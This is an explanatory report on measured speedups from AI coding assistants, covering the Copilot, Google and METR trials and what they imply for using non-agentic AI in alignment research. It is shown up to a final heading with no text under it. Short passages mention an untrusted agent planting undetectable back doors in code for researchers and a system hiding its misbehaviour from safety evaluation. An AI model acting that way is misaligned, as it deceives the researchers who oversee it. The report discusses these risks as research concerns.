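# Measured research speedups from AI assistance and what they imply for alignment research

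## What a research speedup measures and why it matters for alignment

A research speedup is the factor by which AI tools raise the rate at which people do research. Since 2023, economists, AI companies and independent evaluators have tried to measure it, mostly among programmers, with results ranging from a 19% slowdown to self-reported fourfold gains. These figures bear on how much AI assistants would help researchers make advanced AI safe if developers delayed autonomous agents and used the extra time for that work.

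Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Some of it concerns badly stated goals, where a system can satisfy the developer's wording and still do harm. Some concerns systems that learn a goal that happens to fit the training examples, so they behave as intended throughout training but depart from the intended goal in use. A tool period would be a time when people use capable AI under human direction and hold back agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out many steps towards a goal without a human directing each step.

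Several researchers have proposed relying on this less autonomous kind of AI. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each perform a bounded task, with agents as one class of product among many. On Drexler's account, AI takes over more and more of the tasks in AI development, so the technology can improve itself recursively without a self-improving agent. People could then apply high-level services to safety problems before anyone builds a general agent. He argues that the risky agents are optional, but he does not say that all agents are dangerous, and his services include some task-oriented agents.

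In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", a system that learns to explain data and estimate probabilities but has no goals to pursue in the world. It would assign probabilities to many candidate theories and suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish them. Humans would run the experiments and feed the results back. The team wants to use this cycle to study whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent and, if so, how. They would keep agents out of that work because an untrusted agent might fool the researchers it was helping, for instance by proposing code with a back door that they could not detect. They grant that a system that only answers questions still affects the world through the people who act on its answers, and that whether it could develop hidden goals needs more study.

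Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, has since published a formal safety case for the design, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The paper again presents the system as a research accelerator, for AI safety among other fields, but addresses only the risk that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. It also names agentic extensions as a direction of current work, which suggests that even here non-agentic AI is a temporary stage. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues more broadly for using AI labour on the alignment problem, and considers automating alignment research an especially important part of this.

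Bengio and colleagues expect their tool to "dramatically accelerate scientific progress". Whether a tool period would be worth having depends a good deal on how large that acceleration is. The published figures are easy to misread because people use "speedup" for at least four quantities.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Task speedup | The time a given task takes without AI, divided by the time it takes with AI |
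| Value uplift | How many times more valuable a worker's total output is with AI than without it |
| Researcher uplift | The factor by which AI multiplies one researcher's effective research output, with computing power held fixed |
| R&D speedup | The factor by which AI raises the overall pace of a research programme, given its staff, computing power and other inputs |

### Time saved and speed gained

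Task speedup is the easiest of these to observe, since it only requires timing the task. Studies usually report it as a percentage change in time. If AI changes the time a task takes by a fraction *c*, the speedup is 1/(1 + *c*). In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the tasks it studied took 19% more time with AI, which is a speedup of 1/1.19, or 0.84x. A task that takes 50% less time has a speedup of 2x, and one that takes 80% less has a speedup of 5x.

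Speedup is not proportional to the percentage of time saved. Going from 80% less time to 90% less doubles the speedup from 5x to 10x. Average speedups can also mislead, and they mean little unless we know how long each task took. Suppose AI shortens one task from ten hours to five and lengthens another from ten to fifteen. The two tasks still take twenty hours in total, but the mean of their speedups (2x and 0.67x) is 1.33x.

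### A worked week

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week coding and 20 hours thinking, and an assistant makes her coding 5x faster but doesn't speed up her thinking. The same work now takes 4 hours of coding and 20 hours of thinking, for a total of 24 hours instead of 40, which is a speedup of 1.67x.

This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a formula from computer architecture. If a share *p* of the time speeds up by a factor *s*, the whole speeds up by

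1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*),

which here is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/5). The part that AI does not touch sets a ceiling. If the assistant wrote all her code in an instant, she would still need her 20 hours of thinking, and the old week could never go more than 2x faster.

She now has 16 hours to spare and uses them to build interactive dashboards for her data, which would have taken her 80 hours by hand. Without AI, her new week would have taken 20 hours of thinking, 20 of coding and 80 of dashboards, or 120 hours in all. She did it in 40, so if someone asks how long her past week's work would have taken without AI, the accurate answer is three times as long.

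But she never built such dashboards before, probably because they weren't worth the time. Suppose they are worth only a fifth as much as 80 hours of her ordinary work, which is 16 ordinary hours. Her week is then worth 56 ordinary hours instead of 40, so her value uplift is 1.4x. One tool, used by one person in one week, has produced a speedup of 3x, 1.67x or 1.4x, depending on which question is asked.

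The result depends on how much the dashboards are worth. If they are worth a fraction *f* of the time they would take to make by hand, value uplift is 1 + 2*f*. This is 3x when *f* is 1 and 1.67x, the same as in the old week, when *f* is one third. When *f* is zero, AI has added nothing, even though she could still truthfully report 3x.

In a note on how people shift their time between tasks, METR (2026) calls the 1.67x "uplift on old tasks" and the 3x "uplift on new tasks", and argues that value uplift should normally fall between them. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove this for a person who divides a fixed number of hours to produce the most value, provided that doubling every output doubles the value. With AI, our researcher could do 1.67 times as much of her old mix of work, so her value uplift is at least 1.67x if she chooses well. Before AI, she could have done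 a third of her new mix in a 40-hour week, but she preferred the old mix. A third of the new mix was therefore worth no more than her old week's work, so all of it is worth at most three times as much.

Her actual 1.4x is below that range, so one of the conditions must have failed. She may have chosen badly, or she may have had no more of the old work to do because she had run out of ideas worth coding. METR lists other ways the ordering can fail in practice. People divide their time according to the speedup they perceive, which may differ from the real one, and they sometimes put hours into a tool now because they expect it to benefit them later. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, adds convenience, organisational policy and the fact that coding with AI can be fun.

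METR's note contains an example with nearly the same numbers but a much better outcome. An engineer writes documents, which take an hour each, and pull requests (packaged code changes that colleagues review), which take five hours by hand and one with AI. The value of the day is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. Uplift is again 1.67x on old tasks and 3x on new tasks, but value rises 2.24x because the extra code is worth having. The difference between such cases depends partly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input, such as code, can replace another, such as thinking. If code and documents had value only in fixed proportions, the engineer's value uplift would fall to 1.67x, which is Amdahl's result. If code could readily replace documents, it would rise above 2.24x. Amdahl's ceiling therefore applies to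 a fixed list of tasks, and a worker who can usefully change the list may exceed it.

Cunningham and Whitfill call tasks that people take on only because AI has made them quick "Cadillac tasks". One of them began building personal apps once a model could produce a working one at the first attempt, which cut the time needed from months to minutes. He had written almost no personal software before, and they take this as evidence that the apps were never worth much relative to the time they would have taken. They show that uplift on such new tasks can overstate the gain in value by an arbitrarily large factor. A few of these tasks can distort the speedup measured over a whole week. In its write-up of a survey of technical workers, METR gives the hypothetical example of someone who spends 4 hours of a working week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI does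 nothing for the other 90% of the week, the speedup comes to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9x.

Value is more useful to know than speed, but it can't be timed directly. METR's survey defined it as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable", and METR concedes that respondents find it harder to think about than speed. Much of the published evidence therefore measures time, and readers have to work out how much of that time went to valuable work.

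### From one researcher to a research programme

Researcher uplift is value uplift when only research counts as value. If the researcher's dashboards and code all serve her research, and 1.4x is a fair estimate of what they contribute, then her researcher uplift is also 1.4x. An assistant that mainly handled her expense claims might raise her value uplift more than her researcher uplift.

Kwa distinguishes two meanings of the term. A 2x serial uplift means AI is as useful as having every researcher work twice as fast at everything, while a 2x parallel uplift means it is as useful as having twice as many researchers. Parallel uplift is usually worth less because researchers have to divide the work and keep each other informed, and some steps can't start until others finish. Saying that AI is "like having another colleague" is therefore different from saying that it has doubled someone's speed.

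The pace of machine learning research depends on computing power as well as researchers. A researcher who writes code five times faster still has to wait for the training run. Kwa uses an approximation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which R&D speedup equals serial researcher uplift raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by growth in computing power raised to the power 0.45. If computing power is fixed, an uplift of 2.83x yields an R&D speedup of 1.77x. With the same formula, our researcher's 1.4x becomes about 1.2x, if all her colleagues gain as much as she does. Using her 3x by mistake would give 1.8x. The exponents are disputable estimates, but any formula that gives computing power substantial weight will produce an R&D speedup smaller than the researcher uplift when computing power is fixed.

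A measured speedup of AI research and development as a whole may not apply to alignment research, because it covers work on capabilities as well as safety. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams do. The paper suggests that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. For example, a system that hides its misbehaviour can make it difficult to judge whether a safety technique has worked.

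### How studies arrive at a figure

Finding out how long a task would have taken without AI requires an estimate or a comparison. In a randomized trial, experimenters randomly choose which tasks or people get AI. This makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, so a difference in completion time beyond what luck would produce is the effect of the AI. A confidence interval is a range that reflects how much luck could have affected the result. If experimenters repeated a trial many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95 out of 100 intervals would contain the true effect. METR found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer (a speedup of 0.98x to 0.72x). The size of the effect is therefore quite uncertain, but the interval just excludes no effect at all.

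Randomization makes a comparison fair only for the people and tasks included in the study. If those included differ from those left out, the resulting bias, called a selection effect, can make a figure too high or too low. About 2% of the people METR emailed for its survey responded, and METR suspects that those who finish such a survey may have thought unusually hard about AI or hold unusual views on it. If they are also the keenest users of AI, the survey's figures will be too high. A trial's figures can be too low if developers who expect AI to help them greatly decline to join because they might have to work without it. In an update on its second developer trial, METR (2026) attributed a worsening selection problem mainly to developers' rising expectations of AI and partly to lower pay.

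Some developers in that trial also told METR that they now attempted different kinds of tasks, ones better suited to AI agents. Perfect randomization would not fix this problem, because the tasks people bring to a trial already reflect the tools they are used to. METR thinks the tasks in its own trials plausibly fell between the mix people would choose without AI and the mix they would choose with it. For the researcher with the dashboards, a trial on such a mixture would give a speedup between 1.67x and 3x, even though the value of her work had risen only 1.4x.

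## Trials that found faster work or more output, 2022 to 2024

The first controlled trials of AI coding assistants found gains, some of them large, and these results shaped expectations for several years. The best-known trial began in May 2022, a month before GitHub Copilot became generally available. Copilot suggests the next lines of code, or a whole function, as a programmer types. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, recruited 95 freelance programmers through Upwork and randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's Codex model. The other 50 worked without it but could search the web.

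Every programmer had to write a toy HTTP server in JavaScript, a program that reads a web request and returns the right page or error code. The researchers supplied a skeleton of the code and twelve automatic tests, which the programmers could see but not change. They timed each programmer from opening the assignment until a version passed all twelve tests. Programmers earned $160 if they finished within half an hour and $20 if they took more than two and a half hours.

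Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the other group took 161. The Copilot group took 55.8% less time (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%), which is a speedup of 2.26x (1.27x to about 9x). Readers could easily take the paper's phrase "55.8% faster" to mean a speedup of 1.56x.

Only 35 people in each group finished, so the comparison leaves out about a quarter of the people randomly assigned, and the remaining groups may differ in more than their tools. The study did not examine code quality. Three of its four authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. Both groups estimated, on average, that Copilot had raised or would have raised their productivity by 35%. The group without Copilot had seen only a one-minute video of it, so these estimates may have reflected expectations as much as experience.

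Later papers cited the toy server result in much broader discussions. A follow-up paper, *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), repeated the 55.8% figure and predicted that generative AI would affect every sector of the global economy. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, treats the figure as the central result in early productivity research.

*Significant Productivity Gains through Programming with Large Language Models* (Weber, Brandmaier and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 24 programmers did Python tasks with Copilot's suggestions, with a chat system running on GPT-3, or with only a web browser. AI assistance increased the rate at which they satisfied the tasks' requirements by 65%, according to *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), the paper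 on METR's first developer trial.

### A harder task at Google

In the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues built on the server exercise with a task closer to ordinary work at Google (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). They gave 96 of the company's engineers ten unfamiliar files containing 474 lines of code. The engineers had to add a service that logs messages, update the build and test files to match, and get all the tests to pass. Half of them could use three AI features: code completion, a paste function that adapts copied code to its new surroundings, and a box where they could describe a change in plain English and receive proposed code.

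Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes taken by those without it. A simple test on the logarithms of the times gave a p-value of 0.038, meaning that if AI had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time. This is below the 5% threshold researchers usually use for statistical significance.

The result was no longer statistically significant once the team adjusted for differences between the engineers. Their best-fitting model puts the effect at 21% less time (p = 0.086), with an interval from 40% less time to 3% more. One reason is that, by chance, 44% of the AI group coded for at least five hours a day, against 28% of the other group. Such people took about 32% less time when the model held AI use constant. Based on the paper's coefficients, this imbalance is about large enough to explain why the estimated time saving falls from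 26%, when the model adjusts only for familiarity with the language and the task, to 21%, when it adjusts for the engineers' habits and seniority.

Paradis and colleagues report in their abstract that AI "significantly shortened" the time on task. The simple comparison was statistically significant, but the 21% estimate that follows this claim was not. The trial's results are consistent with anything from almost no gain to a substantial one.

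### Output in ordinary jobs

Laboratory trials time one task, but employers want to know how much more work gets done in a normal week. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed three trials that companies had run to decide whether to adopt Copilot. The trials ran between September 2022 and December 2023 at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture, and an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer. The companies randomly chose which developers or teams got access first. After exclusions, the data cover 4,867 developers, and the main outcome is the number of pull requests each completed per week.

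Many developers ignored the offer of Copilot. At Microsoft, 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks, and the figure rose to 42.5% only after further emails months later. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on people who adopted Copilot because it was offered to them. Suppose half of a group adopts the tool and the whole group's output rises by 5% relative to a group without access. If the offer didn't affect the output of those who ignored it, the adopters' output must have risen by 10%.

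By this method, adopters completed 26% more pull requests. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate could vary by chance, is 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 6% to 46%. The separate estimates are 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer. Only Microsoft's is statistically distinguishable from zero.

The 26% estimate also depends on choices in the analysis. Cui and colleagues gave more weight to weeks in which the groups with and without early access differed most in their use of Copilot. This is sensible because those weeks are the most informative, but without the weights the estimate is 19% and no longer significant. They also left out an earlier Accenture trial, which the company abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants. The estimate from that trial was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points,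 and its records of who used the tool were incomplete. Including it lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

The main results are easier to compare as ratios:

| Trial | Participants | Reported result | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | 55.8% less time on one task | 2.26x (1.27x to 9.1x) |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | 21% less time on one task | 1.27x (0.97x to 1.67x) |
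| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers at three firms | 26% more pull requests a week | 1.26x (1.06x to 1.46x) |

*Vibe Coding* describes the field trials as having roughly halved the early 55% figure, but that figure is a saving in time, while the trials measured a rise in output. A programmer who needs 55.8% less time can do 126% more of the same task per hour, so the gain in output fell from 126% to 26%, or by about four fifths.

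The laboratory and field results could be compatible. Cui and colleagues suggest that Copilot helps less with some real coding tasks, and that developers may not spend all the time they save on more coding. By Amdahl's law, a 2.26x speedup on coding alone would raise a week's output by 26% if coding took about 37% of the week. This calculation is only an illustration, since the trials did not measure how the developers spent their time.

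### Artificial tasks and elastic counts

The toy server is unlike most software work because a programmer can write it without knowing an existing codebase, and the tests define exactly when it is finished. Becker and colleagues add that AI models have probably seen a lot of similar code in training, which may give them an advantage they would not have on unusual problems. Google's task was less artificial, because the engineers had to navigate the company's own infrastructure, but it still had a clear end point and needed no more than about three hours. A research project rarely has tests that determine when it is finished. Mert Demirer, who worked on both Copilot papers, told MIT Sloan that giving workers a set task in a laboratory is "an artificial setting".

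Field trials use real work, but developers can change the size of the unit that researchers count. If a developer used to put three fixes into one pull request and now submits each separately, her count triples although she has done no more work. Counts of commits, the smaller saved changes that make up a pull request, have the same problem, and lines of code can increase because an assistant writes a longer version of the same function. Becker and colleagues found gains of 14% to 51% in field studies that used such measures, and objected that none of them had fixed its outcome in advance. In their own trial at METR, developers listed their tasks before the researchers randomly chose which ones they could do with AI.

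Cui and colleagues argue that an organisation's conventions keep the scope of a pull request fairly stable. That is plausible for a company as a whole, but people who start using Copilot may also start dividing their work differently. The other outcomes are ambiguous. Commits rose by 14%, which was not statistically significant, while builds (attempts to compile the code into a working program) rose by 38%. The extra builds could reflect more work or more trial and error, and at Accenture the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%. At Microsoft, reviewers approved about 10% more of the pull requests they saw, which is evidence against a fall in quality, though smaller pull requests would also be easier to approve.

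Analysts can also influence a result by choosing which measure to emphasise after seeing the data. Researchers guard against this by registering their main outcome before a trial begins. Peng (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work*, registered the three company trials only in October 2024, after they had ended, and listed six primary outcomes. With six outcomes, one or two may look significant by chance. Cui and colleagues acknowledge the lack of advance registration and explain that the companies ran the trials for business reasons. They also report the weaker results alongside the 26%, so readers can see how much the result varies with the measure.

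### Why senior researchers may gain less

Individual gains can also differ widely from the average. At Microsoft, adopting Copilot raised pull requests by an estimated 40% among junior developers and 7% among senior ones. When the same developers are grouped by time at the company, the estimates are 39% for newer staff and 13% for longer-serving staff. Neither gap is statistically significant on its own. Peng and colleagues likewise found larger gains among programmers with fewer years of experience (p = 0.06). *Generative AI and labour productivity* (2024), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, found that a coding assistant at the Chinese company Ant Group raised code output by more than 50%, but the gain was statistically significant only among junior staff.

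Google's trial provides almost no evidence that senior engineers gain more from AI. Paradis and colleagues suggest that they may, and their estimate leans in that direction, but its p-value is 0.71.

A larger gain for novices makes sense because a completion tool supplies syntax, standard patterns and the names of library functions, which a beginner would have to look up and an expert often already knows. Senior people also tend to write less code. If someone codes for 4 hours in a 40-hour week, a tool that wrote all of that code instantly would let her finish the same work in 36 hours, a speedup of only 1.11x. Much of what a senior researcher contributes is choosing questions worth asking and noticing when a result looks wrong, and none of these trials measured either.

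Applying the 26% average to a team of experienced researchers could greatly overstate how much these tools helped them. If the Microsoft estimates are right, the figure for senior developers was closer to 7%. A senior researcher who has to use an unfamiliar programming language, however, is a beginner at that task and may benefit like one.

### Why the results do not combine into one number

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and concluded that their measures differ too much to pool effect sizes statistically. The papers used 187 distinct measures of productivity or closely related outcomes, while a typical paper used about five. Even "task completion time" could be measured in minutes, as a percentage estimate or by a developer's answer on an agreement scale. Comparing such results can show whether two studies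 found effects in the same direction, but usually not whether the effects were the same size.

About 63% of the findings on productivity itself were positive, 10% were negative and most of the rest were neutral. The positive share was 71% for measures of developers' perceptions and 55% for objective measures. Part of this gap may come from the survey questions. A developer who disagrees that AI has improved her productivity might mean that it made no difference or that it made her slower, and the scale doesn't distinguish the two. These percentages also give every finding equal weight, whether it comes from a small survey or a trial with thousands of people.

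Studies also rarely examined the circumstances that might explain their disagreements. Wittig and colleagues found that junior developers seemed to benefit more, but results for senior developers ranged from declines to larger gains than juniors saw. They conclude that the evidence does not yet support "simple, context-independent conclusions" about whether AI assistants raise productivity.

The tools have also changed since these trials. The company trials tested the Copilot of 2022 and 2023, which mainly completed code that a developer had begun. Weber and colleagues added a chat system, and Google's features could also edit code on request, but in each case the programmer directed the work step by step. None tested the agents of 2026. In a tool period, people would direct AI about as closely as these programmers did, but the models would be far more capable, so the gains measured between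 2022 and 2024 could be too low an estimate for that period, even where the method was sound.

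## The METR trial that found a slowdown, and its unreliable repeat

METR's first developer trial, which ran from February to June 2025, timed experienced programmers on their own work. The trials of 2022 to 2024 had timed people on a set exercise or counted what they produced in their ordinary jobs. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, including scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, and the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects were ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code.

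### How the trial worked

Each developer first listed issues that the project needed to address anyway, such as bugs to fix or features to add. METR asked for issues that would take no more than about two hours, so developers broke up larger ones where they could. They then forecast how long each issue would take them with and without AI. After the forecasts, the researchers used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on each issue. Because the list was already fixed, splitting work into smaller pieces could not inflate the result, as it can when researchers count pull requests.

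On issues randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Cursor completes code as the programmer types and answers questions about the code. It also has an agent mode, in which the model searches the project, edits files and runs commands, and the programmer then accepts or rejects the changes. On the other issues, developers could use search engines but not generative AI.

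Developers worked on the issues in any order, recorded their screens, and submitted the results to their projects, where a colleague usually reviewed them. They reported how long they had actively worked on each issue, including time spent on any changes the reviewer asked for. METR paid them $150 an hour. They completed 246 issues, which took an average of two hours each. AI was allowed on 136 of them and not allowed on the other 110.

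To estimate the effect of AI, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation:

log *T* = α + β·*AI* + δ·log *F* + ε

Here *T* is the time an issue took, *AI* is 1 if the issue was randomly assigned to allow AI and 0 if it wasn't, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation the equation doesn't explain. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so β measures a proportional effect. If two issues have the same forecast, the one with AI allowed should take e^β times as long as the other. The estimate of β was about 0.174, and e^0.174 is about 1.19, which gives the 19% slowdown.

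Roughly, this method compares how far issues overran their forecasts with and without AI. The forecasts matter because the issues randomly assigned to allow AI happened to be slightly harder. Developers had expected those to take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the rest. AI-allowed issues took 34% longer before this adjustment and 19% longer after it. Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so its outcome could not have influenced the forecasts.

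The 19% slowdown is the effect of allowing AI, whether or not the developer used it. In the recordings that METR analysed, developers did not prompt a model on about 16% of AI-allowed issues. If being allowed to use AI made no difference on those issues, the slowdown on the others would be about 23%. AI-allowed issues took longer at almost every point in the range from the quickest to the slowest, so a few very slow sessions do not explain the result.

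### Believed and measured speed

Before the results were in, METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict them, and paid for accuracy.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64x |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32x |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25x |
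| Measured result | +19% | 0.84x |

None of the machine learning experts predicted a slowdown. The developers' error is more surprising, because they had just done the work. On a two-hour issue, they thought AI had saved them 24 minutes, but it had added about 23.

The developers misjudged AI's overall effect on their speed, but their time forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which issues were long. They also had some sense of where AI would help. The slowdown was smaller on issues where they had forecast a larger saving, and AI did not slow them down on issues where they had predicted a saving of a third or more.

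In a note on how it presented the trial, METR (2025) judged this gap between belief and measurement to be better established than the slowdown. The confidence interval for the slowdown extends down to a 2% increase in time per issue, which is close to zero but far from the 20% decrease developers believed they had seen. METR also expects the gap to hold in more settings than the 19% slowdown.

The trial does not explain why the gap arose. When Davison asked Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, about it for the IBM newsletter article *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Rush replied that their work "does not fully speak to" it. Developers may have mistaken ease for speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial, though others noticed no difference in effort. Developers also did each issue only once, so they could not compare how long the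 same issue took with and without AI.

These developers overstated the benefit of AI by a factor of about 1.5, calculated by dividing the speedup they believed they got by the measured one. That factor comes from 16 people using the tools of early 2025, so using it to correct other people's estimates would be a mistake. But the finding may already have changed how some people answer such questions. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, its own staff reported smaller gains than any other subgroup, and METR suspects this is because they had the earlier overestimate in mind.

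### Where the time went

The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, almost a third of all the time worked, in steps of about ten seconds. They then discarded faulty recordings and those that disagreed with the developer's reported time, which left 84 hours. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for the model (about 4%) and checking or cleaning up its output (about 9%). They were also idle somewhat more of the time. The labellers started with the shorter recordings, so these shares may not hold for longer issues.

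Becker and colleagues then considered 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five of them:

- **Too much optimism about AI.** Nobody had to use AI, so a developer who noticed that it was slowing her down could have stopped. Developers who believed that it was helping had no reason to.
- **Familiarity with the project.** AI slowed developers more on the types of task they knew best. On unfamiliar ones it could help a great deal: a developer who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain steps of saving code) for the first time thought AI had saved three hours.
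- **Large, complex projects.** Developers said that models did worse in big codebases and sometimes changed unrelated parts of the code, which they then had to find and undo.
- **Unreliable output.** Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the model's proposals in Cursor. Three quarters said they read every line of AI code they used, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.
- **Unwritten knowledge.** A maintainer may know that an odd line has to stay because older software depends on it. The model had no access to such knowledge, and developers found it hard to put into a prompt.

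Three of the five explanations for the slowdown are about experts working on old, large codebases, and would matter much less to someone starting a small project. The evidence is suggestive at best. It comes mostly from interviews and comparisons within small subgroups, and METR warns that the trial was too small to test so many explanations properly.

The evidence for nine other explanations was mixed or missing. Some developers said they had used AI more than usual because they were in an experiment, but their results were similar to everyone else's. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also chose the order of their issues, and the researchers could not rule out that they left the AI-allowed ones for times when they were tired.

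The evidence went against the remaining six explanations, which were mainly about flaws in the experiment:

- an unfamiliar code editor
- developers breaking the rules on AI use
- unfinished issues
- the way METR measured time
- the choice of statistical method
- outdated models

Times measured from the recordings gave a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the developers' own reports on the same issues. Labellers found forbidden use of AI in only 3 of 54 recordings.

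### Objections to the result

The sample of sixteen developers is small, and the confidence interval does not fully reflect that. The calculation treats the 246 issues as separate pieces of evidence, so it accounts for chance in how the issues were randomly assigned, but not in which developers METR recruited. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI, so the average slowdown is not due to just one or two people. A different sixteen might still have produced a different result, and METR does not claim that its developers represent most programmers.

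Critics can also point to the participants' limited experience with the tools. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted that their exposure to language models varied. Nearly all had used something like ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor. Becker and colleagues reply that people who had used Cursor before were slowed about as much as those who hadn't, and that the slowdown stayed about the same when each developer's first eight AI-allowed issues were excluded. Developers did not clearly improve over their first 50 hours with Cursor. The one person with more than 50 hours was faster with AI. That could mean the skill takes a long time to learn, or that this developer had become worse at working without AI, but one person's results aren't enough to tell which.

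There is little disagreement about the age and size of the projects. METR says its results are compatible with large gains on new, small codebases, and accepts that better models could reverse the result even for these developers. In *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, the engineer Goedecke praised the trial for using the best tools available when many studies still tested much older models. But developers completed most of the issues in February and March 2025, before Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus.

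The maintainer of jsdom, which imitates much of a web browser in JavaScript, took part over about a month of weekends. He expected one performance problem to take half an hour, but with AI it took more than four hours. A batch of tests he expected to take one hour took even longer than the performance problem. He had also overestimated some tasks and underestimated others when working without AI, and he decided to trust the average across all the developers over his own unlucky results.

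He was most surprised by how poorly the model fitted in with the existing code. It ignored conventions it could have copied from neighbouring files, so he had to keep checking its work and rewriting his prompts. AI made repetitive jobs more fun, but he doubted it made them faster. He didn't think inexperience was a major cause of the slowdown, since he had found agent mode easy to learn. He thought it was better to run several agents at once and review each one's work while the others continued. The trial could not measure that way of working, which within a year had become one of the reasons METR could no longer trust its method.

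### The repeat

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more people. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, and warned that they were unreliable. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 new ones joined. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. Developers again listed their tasks before METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one.

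| Group | Change in time with AI (95% interval) | Speedup (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |
| Repeat, 10 returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) |
| Repeat, 47 new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) |

METR's post calls the new results "speedups" of −18% and −4%. The percentages are changes in time, so the minus signs mean that tasks took less time with AI, although "a speedup of −18%" sounds like a slowdown. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) describes a different mistake in posts that claimed METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. Even at face value, 18% less time would be a 22% gain in speed. More importantly, both intervals include no effect, and METR does not regard the estimates as reliable.

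The returning developers' result is nevertheless hard to reconcile with the first trial. If the two estimates were independent, the gap between them would be about 2.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 2% of the time. This calculation is rough, because six of the original developers did not return and the others may have submitted different kinds of task. The difference between returning and new developers is only about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. If it is real, it is puzzling, because the new developers worked on a wider range of projects, some smaller and less mature, where METR would have expected AI to help more.

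### How the design broke down

This kind of trial needs developers willing to do some of their work without AI, and by late 2025 METR had trouble finding them. More developers said they would not want to do half their work without it, even when METR was paying them for tasks they chose themselves. One developer from the first trial was torn between wanting to provide new data and liking AI too much to give it up. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, though METR (2026) attributes the difficulty more to rising expectations of AI than to the lower rate.

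Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. METR believes that fewer than half of all tasks were withheld.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on five of them and 60% on the other five. Using AI on all ten would cut her total from 20 hours to 13, a saving of 35% and a speedup of 1.54x. If she submits only the five where AI helps least, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%, or a speedup of 1.11x. Collecting more data from her in the same way would not correct the error.

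Some developers also failed to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. This is a separate problem that undermines the random comparison. If people abandon their longest tasks when they can't use AI, the ones they complete will be unusually short, and AI will look less useful than it is. Unfinished tasks were split much more evenly in the first trial, with seven in the no-AI group and six in the AI-allowed group.

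Many developers had started using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which made it harder to tell how long a task had taken. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends ten minutes explaining it, waits forty minutes and then spends ten minutes checking the result. She saves no time if she does nothing while she waits, but if she does other useful work, the task takes only twenty minutes of her time, a speedup of 3x. Developers told METR that they often worked on an unrelated task during the wait and found it hard to say how much time each had taken.

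If some of the improvement between the two trials came from handing whole tasks to agents, that part might be lost in a tool period. The results do not separate it from the benefit of better models that people direct closely.

### Why the estimate is probably too low

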